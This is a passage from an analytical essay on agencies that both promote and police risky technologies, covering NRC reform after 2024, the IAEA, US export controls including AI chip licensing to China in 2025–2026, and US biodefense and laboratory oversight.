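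The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant happened under the NRC, whose mandate was purely protective. On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and shared the lessons. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for nearly a year, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It did not come to oppose nuclear power, and it granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors during the 1980s.

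The NRC made its rules stricter around 1980, just as the Cold War was intensifying again. This is some evidence that rivalry alone does not turn regulators into promoters, but it is weaker than it looks. Utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and civilian nuclear power no longer seemed important to the contest with the Soviet Union. The Three Mile Island accident had also made safety failures hard for overseers to ignore.

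### Reform since 2024

By the 2020s nuclear power had regained strategic importance, and both parties in Congress wanted the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to revise its mission statement to provide for efficient regulation that does not unnecessarily limit civilian use of nuclear energy. The commissioners approved the new statement in January 2025. It still begins with public health and safety, but adds that the NRC protects them by "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology. The NRC used much the same language in October 2026 to justify a new licensing rule.

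This duty is milder than the one Congress gave the AEC in 1954. A regulator can enable an industry by deciding quickly, even when it rejects an application. But the new duty makes speed and the number of new reactors natural measures of success.

President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with an executive order on reforming the NRC. He set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, ordered a complete revision of the agency's regulations, and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. He also ordered staff cuts, though teams that license new reactors could grow. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

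Most of the reasoning in Trump's order concerns cost and delay. He criticized the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, taking too long to review applications and trying to protect people from very remote risks. He also argued that nuclear power would reduce dependence on geopolitical rivals and supply electricity for artificial intelligence. In another order that day, he noted that 87 percent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries, meaning Russia and China.

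Utilities were already complaining about delay in the 1960s, long before the competition with China. Rivalry is therefore unlikely to be the source of the complaint, though it may help explain why the complaint is now so influential in Washington. The ADVANCE Act preceded Trump's return to office, so the change of government cannot explain all of the changes, but they became faster and more forceful within months of his return.

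In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. The 1974 law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson called the dismissal unlawful, while the White House said that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Murray had similar legal protection when he voted against the Lake Erie reactor in 1956. Commissioners who expect to lose their jobs for disagreeing have less reason to vote as he did.

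The new rules began to arrive in 2026. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the agency's most consequential in a generation. In September the NRC proposed a broader revision that, according to Newsroom America, would give both existing plants and new applicants more flexibility. On October 22 it completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order. Companies can now support an application with data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy Department or the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department.

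Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reproduces the NRC's announcement, explains that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule could avoid much repeated work, but it also partly reverses Congress's reasoning in 1974, when it wanted an independent regulator to check the developer's demonstration reactors. The NRC can still reject the developer's evidence, but reviewers with a deadline have a strong incentive to accept it.

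Under a rule of October 30, most contested licensing hearings are meant to finish in about a year, and the simplest in about six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new kinds of reactors and issues that matter for safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that this would use the experts where they were most needed, and the committee's chairman supported the change (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

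Under the new rule, the committee would still review a reactor as unusual as the 1956 breeder. But its warning about meltdowns in the 1960s concerned larger versions of a familiar design, which a busy official might now treat as routine. The rule also covers emerging safety issues, but the committee discovered the meltdown issue only by examining those ordinary-looking reactors.

Defenders of the wider reforms argue that slow reviews also do harm, because a utility that cannot build a reactor may burn coal or gas instead. They also expect many new designs to be safer than existing plants. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, responded to the 2025 order by warning that damage to the NRC's independence would lead to a serious accident, and that the industry would fail if it did not put safety first. AEC officials had already recognized in the 1950s that an accident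 could set nuclear power back by many years.

The NRC's duties and reporting line have shifted toward promoting nuclear power, although it still has a legal duty to protect the public. Faster approvals are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either less wasted time or less careful reviews. If the NRC rejected a reactor that the White House favored, or imposed a costly safety requirement on it, that would be good evidence that the agency still prioritizes safety.

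### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Since 1957, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has required it both to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. No government has managed to split this dual mandate. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested its first hydrogen device. The IAEA uses inspections and other checks on nuclear material, known as safeguards, to look for diversion to weapons. Preventing reactor accidents remains mainly a national responsibility.

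Safeguards have become a larger part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. They took only a small part of its regular budget in the early 1960s, when few countries had accepted inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required most countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. In recent years safeguards have taken more than a third of the regular budget, well above the share for nuclear power. The regular budget understates the agency's promotional work, because member countries pay for much of its technical assistance through separate voluntary contributions.

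Promoting nuclear energy has probably done less harm at the IAEA than at the AEC because it helps the IAEA gain access. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the agency's support for peaceful nuclear energy as an incentive for countries to join. A country that wants help with a reactor or a cancer clinic has a reason to admit inspectors, whereas the AEC's safety reviews only slowed the reactors it wanted to promote. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated despite their rivalry. Hatz reports an argument that the treaty became possible once they were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them.

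The IAEA's weakness has been its limited power. It cannot punish a country, and its 35-member board can only refer a case to the UN Security Council. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the agency's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Inspectors had little access to sites that a government had not declared, which explains why they missed the work better than any wish to promote reactors does. After investigating, the agency found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

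## Export control agencies since 1949

Export controls apply earlier than nuclear safeguards, which check what a country does with material it already has. They apply when a company asks to send something abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides most requests for products with civilian uses. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and houses the US AI institute.

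Rivalry should affect an export control office differently from the Atomic Energy Commission. The AEC could compete with the Soviet Union by building reactors, but export officials competed mainly by refusing sales, which usually served their protective mission too.

### What a license does

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale or group of sales, and a company whose product needs one must get it before shipping. The Congressional Research Service (2019) lists Commerce, State and Energy as the three departments that run licensing programs. Commerce mainly handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. For example, the same machine tool can shape propellers for cargo ships and submarines.

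Most exports need no license. To find out whether a sale needs one, the exporter checks whether the product is on a control list, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. If a license is needed, BIS shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can object. Officials may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. Some applications face a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Officials review others case by case, without a preferred answer.

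Refusing an export license protects people by keeping a dangerous capability from someone who may use it to do harm. As in the multitask model, the cost of a refusal is easier to measure than its benefit, because nobody can count the weapons that a foreign army failed to build. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) notes that controls may be ineffective if foreign suppliers offer the same product, and may also put American firms at a disadvantage. A government that wants its refusals to work therefore needs other exporting countries to refuse as well.

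### The Soviet embargo and the return of trade

Congress passed the Export Control Act in February 1949, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, to replace temporary controls left over from the Second World War. The law had three purposes, none of which was to encourage trade: preventing shortages at home, supporting foreign policy, and exercising "the necessary vigilance over exports" for national security.

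The United States and its West European allies also set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office. A member wanting to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others. West European countries had more trade with the East to lose than the United States did, so their governments pressed for shorter lists and won them in 1954.

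The United States kept wider controls than CoCom required, so European companies could make sales that Washington denied to American ones. Complaints from American business carried more weight once relations with the Soviet Union had eased. In the Export Administration Act of 1969, Congress adopted a policy "to encourage trade with all countries" that had diplomatic or trading relations with the United States, unless the president decided otherwise. The act still restricted goods that could add significantly to another country's military potential and so endanger American security. Export officials had worked under a restrictive law for twenty years, and commercial pressure, helped by a weaker rivalry, had now given them something close to a dual mandate to encourage trade and protect security.

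The Export Administration Act of 1979 went further, requiring officials to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. They also had to consider whether foreign companies sold equivalent products. President Carter signed the Act in September. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and within weeks Carter used the new powers to cut grain sales and tighten restrictions on advanced technology. The Act was the most trade-friendly export law since the Second World War, but it did little to prevent a crackdown when the rivalry intensified.

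Congress wrote the 1979 Act to expire and was slow to replace it. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the Act as defunct for most of the two decades before 2018. Presidents kept the regulations in force through executive orders and emergency powers. The lapse was more serious than an expired authorization to spend because it affected the power to restrict exports, but officials continued to issue and refuse licenses throughout.

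### An office beside the salesmen

For nearly four decades, the Commerce Department's export licensing staff worked alongside officials whose job was to increase exports. From 1980 both groups belonged to the International Trade Administration, the department's main trade promotion agency. Some members of Congress saw a conflict of interest, and Senator Jake Garn proposed moving export controls to an independent Office of Strategic Trade. In 1985 Congress took the milder step of creating a separate under secretary for export administration, and in October 1987 the department opened the Bureau of Export Administration.

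Earlier that year, news had broken that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. The scandal broke after the 1985 law was passed, so it can't explain the law, but both came during a period of renewed tension with the Soviet Union. In this case, rivalry strengthened the export control office by separating it from the officials who promoted exports.

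The separation was less complete than the breakup of the AEC. The new bureau's head still reported to the commerce secretary, who is responsible for promoting exports. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar position in the country's economy ministry before the Fukushima accident.

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but no member can veto another's sale. The United States relaxed its own controls on computers several times during the 1990s. One would expect these changes if the rivalry had been sustaining the restrictions, although computer makers also lobbied for looser controls.

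In April 2002, seven months after the September 11 attacks, the Bureau of Export Administration became the Bureau of Industry and Security. The new name referred to both commerce and protection, but the renaming changed no statute. The legal authority for the bureau's main work was still an emergency declaration.

### Leadership as a purpose

In August 2018, Congress replaced most of the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act, part of that year's defense authorization law. By then China was the main concern. The Congressional Research Service links the new Act to a debate over American technological leadership and over other countries' attempts to obtain critical technology, legally or illegally. The Act is permanent and requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that may need new controls.

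The new law kept the instruction to weigh economic effects and added a purpose. It states that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Congress added that this leadership depends on American companies being competitive in world markets, so officials must keep assessing whether controls damage that leadership.

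This clause can support opposite decisions about the same sale. An official may block the sale of an advanced chip because the buyer would use it to catch up, or approve it because the revenue will pay for the seller's next design. Under the older laws, officials had to balance trade against security. In 2018 Congress made commercial success part of national security, so officials can describe an approval as protecting national security too.

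### Money, staff and workload

The bureau's resources have grown, mostly in response to foreign threats.

| Fiscal year | Funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $95 million | 403 |
| 2024 | About $190 million | 585 |
| 2026 | $235 million | 299 in enforcement |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | 1,077, including 669 in enforcement |

Prices rose by about a third between 2013 and 2024, so the bureau's budget, which doubled before inflation, grew by about 50 percent after it, close to the 45 percent growth in positions. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 60 percent of the new money arrived in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The bureau used that money mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to open an office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan,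 so it decided how many people it needed one year at a time.

The 2027 request would nearly double the bureau's funding from $235 million in 2026 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). This is the president's proposal, and Congress can provide less. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, described the plan to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026. Enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, which accounts for about 83 percent of the total increase (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The licensing unit would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, partly to support enforcement cases. *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, also concludes that almost none of the increase would support licensing.

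Another $20 million would go to investigations under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows the president to impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Kessler told the committee that the bureau had opened more than a dozen of these investigations, and he credited them with "a manufacturing renaissance". Protecting domestic industry from foreign competitors is closer to promoting capability than to preventing harm, and it would receive more new money than licensing. The Senate Appropriations Committee also sees the bureau partly as a promoter of business. Its *Explanatory Statement* for the 2027 bill groups the bureau with trade agencies that together help businesses grow and compete internationally, as well as protect national security.

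Workload is harder to measure than money. Kessler testified that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than staff at similar agencies. He also reported that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the change because 2024 was a low year. In 2023, the disk drive maker Seagate alone received a $300 million penalty for sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

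Still, the recent penalties are evidence of protective work, because some of the largest were against American companies. Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, and the software company Cadence paid $95 million. Enforcement also avoids part of the multitask problem, since overseers can count fines and indictments.

The number of license applications is a poor measure of the burden on licensing staff. An application may cover a spare part, or it may cover tens of thousands of AI chips and require officials to judge what a Chinese technology company will do with them. The most important licensing decisions of the past four years were like the AI chip example.

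### AI chips from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded with slower versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later BIS lowered the limits to cover them. In January 2025, in its last days, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended license requirements to most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries.

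The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that industry and allied governments had protested it. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but in July it agreed to let them resume. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from such sales.

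In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure that BIS uses. The decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar AMD chips from an effective presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

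The government's share rose to 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States, where the government collects the tariff, before going to China. An import tariff avoids two legal obstacles, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for license applications.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the government collected 25 percent of that, it received $600 million in three months, more than twice BIS's annual budget. The money does not go to BIS, but the government now earns this revenue only when it approves sales. The Minerals Management Service had a similar incentive with offshore oil.

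On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential license records that showed how BIS had used its new discretion. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about 880,000, or 26 percent. Some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused, because the BIS tables dated from May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

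The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) objected that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, so the listings are weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear.

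Reports about how BIS made the decisions are more troubling. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and two of them said Kessler had sometimes ordered approvals over other departments' objections (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Giving those departments a role in licensing is one of Biber's remedies for an agency with conflicting goals. The departments can appeal to higher officials and finally to the president, but an appeal is unlikely to succeed when the president has already announced the sales.

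Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached their buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Later that month Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, but didn't explain why. Judging BIS by the number of chips in Chinese data centers would therefore credit it for restrictions that China imposed.

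### The remote access rule

BIS tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, which the existing controls on physical exports did not clearly prevent. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

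The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center with about 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS had approved almost a hundred times as many for direct sale to Alibaba alone. The rule requires a license for the service but does not ban it, so the two policies do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a Chinese company could find it easier to get permission to own the chips than to rent them abroad.

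BIS also saw a high risk that traders would divert advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it began to require licenses for them, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. In the same rule it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended this protection to many more countries. The new requirement would give the bureau many new applications to review, but its budget request includes little extra help for licensing.

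### Two views of selling to a rival

Huang argues that licensed chip sales preserve American influence in China and that restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected market at home. (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) sets out both sides.) Chinese engineers who work with Nvidia's chips write software to suit them, which makes it hard to switch suppliers. Huawei then has fewer customers and less money for research, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips.

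This argument holds only if the buyers remain dependent, and the Chinese government is working to prevent that. Its import limits can also support Huang's case, since Beijing would have less reason to restrict the chips if it saw no danger in relying on them. But a government this alert to the danger is unlikely to let buyers become dependent enough to give Washington much power. The chips also help Chinese developers as soon as they arrive, while any damage to Huawei would take years to appear.

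Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view, that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Computing power is scarce in China, so each shipment lets developers there train or run models they otherwise could not. A seller cannot recall chips once they are in a data center, though it can stop future deliveries. Both executives have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with some of them.

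The revenue share is difficult to defend on security grounds. A 25 percent tariff does not make an H200 in China any less dangerous to the United States, and there is no security reason to charge it on a chip that poses no danger. The best defense is that the tariff reduces sales of a modestly risky chip by raising its price, but officials who wanted fewer sales could have approved fewer.

Even if Huang is right about strategy, the policy would still change the mission of export controls. License officers are trying to prevent harm when they ask whether a buyer might misuse a chip, but they are promoting capability when they ask whether the sale will keep Huawei small. The statute has allowed officials to consider both questions since 2018, so the second may be lawful, but Congress did not create export controls in 1949 for that purpose.

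### Lobbying, scandal and the rival

The loosening of export controls in 2025 and 2026 does not fit the Cold War pattern, in which controls relaxed when tensions did. Washington and Beijing held summits and bargained over chips, but they kept competing over AI. The change of government only partly explains the loosening, since the new administration began by restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. Commercial lobbying and the prospect of a trade deal fit the timing better. Rivalry mattered mainly as a justification, because Nvidia could present its sales as a way to beat Huawei.

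Domestic events also help explain why controls tightened again in November. Huang had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang, who was soon reinstated, has testified that Nvidia's investigations found no evidence to support the allegations against Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote access rule the first policy response to the scandal. But ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access the year before and that the House had passed it. The scandal therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than its content.

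Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the bureau, as it once took over decisions about wilderness areas. By December 4, 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, and a 30-day period in which Congress could block licenses for other advanced chips. The Commerce Department would also have to require tracking of exported chips, and the third bill would restrict chipmaking equipment.

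A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. By then, China was the main technological rival and many members of Congress wanted stricter controls. Over the following year, Nvidia's political position changed much more than the rivalry did.

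## Biodefense and biosafety programs since 1969

Unlike export officials, who can refuse to license a chip without handling it, biodefense researchers usually have to store the hazard they guard against, and sometimes have to make it. The United States has officially limited its biological research to defense since 1969, when President Nixon gave up biological weapons during the Cold War.

### From weapons to defense

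Since the Second World War, the Army had run its germ weapons program from Fort Detrick (called Camp Detrick until 1956) in Frederick, Maryland. When Nixon took office in January 1969, members of Congress pressed him to clarify a policy that no administration had fully reviewed for more than 15 years. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a study that April, partly because he expected criticism.

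On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile of germ weapons and confine its biological research to defensive measures such as vaccines. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, since published by the State Department, Nixon also dropped the joint term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and renamed the biological side "The Biological Research Program". In this case the work changed along with the name. On October 18, 1971, the administration announced that Fort Detrick's biological laboratories would become a cancer research center (Nixon Library, 2023). The Army kept a medical laboratory there to work on defenses against infectious disease.

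Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not lead the United States to reverse its decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons, and then secretly enlarged its own program. By the 1980s American officials strongly suspected this, and the Reagan administration spent more on defensive research but did not return to making weapons. The country had lost little by giving them up, because it could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had no comparable substitute for the bombs and reactors it built.

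### Why defense requires dangerous agents

Researchers cannot ethically infect people with anthrax to test a vaccine, so they vaccinate animals and expose them to live spores. They often use a fine mist because an attacker would probably spread the spores through the air. These tests require a stock of virulent bacteria, equipment to turn them into a mist and staff who can use it, which are much the same things a weapons program would need.

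The overlap is greater when researchers study weapons that an enemy might build. To learn whether a vaccine would protect against a modified strain, they may first have to create that strain. Nixon's memorandum permitted research into the offensive aspects of germs when it was needed to work out a defense. The convention's ban also depends on purpose. It covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification, but the convention has no inspectors to judge what is justified.

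In September 2001 The New York Times revealed how broadly American officials had interpreted this permission. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market to see whether terrorists could do the same, and was planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered. Officials called all three projects defensive, and they may have been right. But a foreign government would have found the projects hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons program, especially since the United States had kept them secret.

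Building a dangerous capability is weak evidence that a biodefense program has drifted from its focus on safety. Better signs are whether the work answers a specific question about protection and whether anyone outside the laboratory can stop it.

### A committee founded over accidents

In October 1974, without any foreign threat, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, created a safety body called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and that July Paul Berg and other leading researchers had asked their colleagues to pause some of these experiments, partly for fear that bacteria carrying tumor virus genes might escape and infect people. NIH's 1976 guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and assigned containment levels to the rest.

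NIH had a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it funded the research it was restricting. It began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and during the 1980s it exempted most of this research from the strictest requirements. Scientists and new biotechnology companies had pressed for these changes, but the evidence also supported relaxing the rules. The weakened bacteria that laboratories used survived poorly outside the lab, and the feared outbreaks had not happened. A safety institution should relax its rules when a hazard turns out to be smaller than it feared, so this was not clearly a drift away from safety.

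The committee later began reviewing human gene therapy trials. In 2019, NIH ended its reviews of individual trials, renamed the committee and broadened its advisory role. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a broader draft replacement. It would cover natural microbes that cause human disease as well as genetically modified ones. It would also apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the study. NIH also intends to reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

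NIH has kept a duty to prevent accidents for fifty years, even though it also funds the research. One likely reason is that the scientists asked for rules themselves and would be among the first victims of an accident. Utilities that wanted reactors in the 1960s, by contrast, asked mainly for faster permits.

### After the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the government's own biodefense program at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

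Congress first tightened control over the germs themselves. A 1996 law had regulated shipments of "select agents", germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous. In 2002 Congress required every laboratory that possessed them to register, and the people who handled them to pass a government background check. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run this program. Its rules cover safety as well as theft, but only for the listed germs and toxins.

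In 2004, Congress tried to create a market for drugs and vaccines that few people would buy in normal times. The Project BioShield law promised $5.6 billion over ten years to companies that developed them. Some companies ran out of money before they had a product to sell, so in 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for the late stages of development. Unlike a nuclear regulator that promotes reactors, both programs promote an industry whose products protect people from the hazard.

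The health department also founded the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on research that others could misuse. The board could recommend that a scientist or journal withhold details but could not order them to.

The health department spent $324 million on defense against germ weapons in fiscal 2001, which ended days before the first anthrax death. It received $2.98 billion for 2002 and $4.04 billion for 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Across the center's full series, which runs to 2008 and includes military spending, almost all the money went to coping with an attack, and less than 2 percent went to efforts to stop states and terrorists from acquiring germ weapons.

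*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) compiles civilian biodefense spending across the government. It separates programs that dealt only with deliberate attacks from those that also served other purposes, such as general disease research or hospital preparedness.

| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefense | Solely against deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 (total) | $24.4 billion | 26% |
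| 2006 | $5.8 billion | 11% |
| 2009 | $8.2 billion | 34% |
| 2013 (estimate) | $5.9 billion | 9% |
| 2014 (requested) | $6.7 billion | 12% |

BioShield distorts the second column because Congress funded it in a few large sums. Without BioShield, the share for 2001–2005 falls to 14 percent. After the 2001 attacks, spending clearly went beyond defense against hostile actors, and most of it could also help against natural epidemics. But agencies had an incentive to describe ordinary health programs as biodefense, and Sell and Watson warn that some budgets stopped listing biodefense separately, which made the total look larger.

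The surge in funding did not last. Total funding was almost the same in 2013 as in 2006, so inflation had reduced its value by about 13 percent. Funding to prepare for an attack fell more than research funding did. The 2014 budget request for state and local health departments was 30 percent below what they had received in 2002, even before adjusting for inflation.

This series is hard to extend to the present. Agencies negotiate their budgets separately, and the White House budget office does not analyze biodefense spending across the government, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018). The budget of ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, which includes BARDA, offers a partial view. In its *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, ASPR asked for $3.3 billion, about 10 percent less than in 2026. It planned to spend less on drugs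 and vaccines against biological threats and more on bringing drug manufacturing back to the United States. Domestic factories could help in an emergency, but funding them is also industrial policy.

### More laboratories, no overseer

Much of the new research needed high-containment laboratories. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories handle germs that can cause serious disease if people inhale them, such as tuberculosis. BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola, and many staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

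The United States had five BSL-4 laboratories before the 2001 attacks. By 2007 GAO counted 15, including at least one still in planning. In 2008, 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories were registered with the CDC, according to a later GAO study reported in The Scientist. The growth began in the 1990s and accelerated after the anthrax letters.

Every additional laboratory adds some risk of an accident or theft, even if it is well run. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious release each year. The chance of at least one release in a year is then about 3 percent with 300 laboratories and about 13 percent with 1,362. An agency that reviews only its own laboratories may see no problem, because none of them has become more dangerous.

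In 2007, twelve federal agencies told GAO that none of them was responsible for tracking the total number of high-containment laboratories in the United States. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) urged the White House to choose one body to decide how many laboratories the country needed, assess their combined risk and set national standards. The president's national security staff did not respond until 2012, when they disagreed with the recommendation. GAO eventually closed it as "not implemented". GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that departments were still assessing only whether laboratories met the departments' own needs.

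The inspectors also lacked independence. In 2017 GAO criticized the select agent program, which then oversaw 276 high-containment laboratories, for its lack of independent oversight, The Scientist reported. The CDC and the Agriculture Department, which run the program, own some of the laboratories it inspects. GAO's testimony *High-Containment Laboratories* summed up a decade of findings by describing federal oversight as duplicative, fragmented and dependent on self-policing.

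Congress and the White House had paid for protection without making anyone responsible for the risks it created, though they had not told anyone to promote dangerous germs. The multitask model helps explain this, since officials could point to a new laboratory or a vaccine contract but could not have shown that having fewer laboratories had prevented an accident.

### Risky pathogen research from 2011 to 2026

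In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations might start a pandemic, so that health officials could watch for them in birds. NIH had helped pay for the work.

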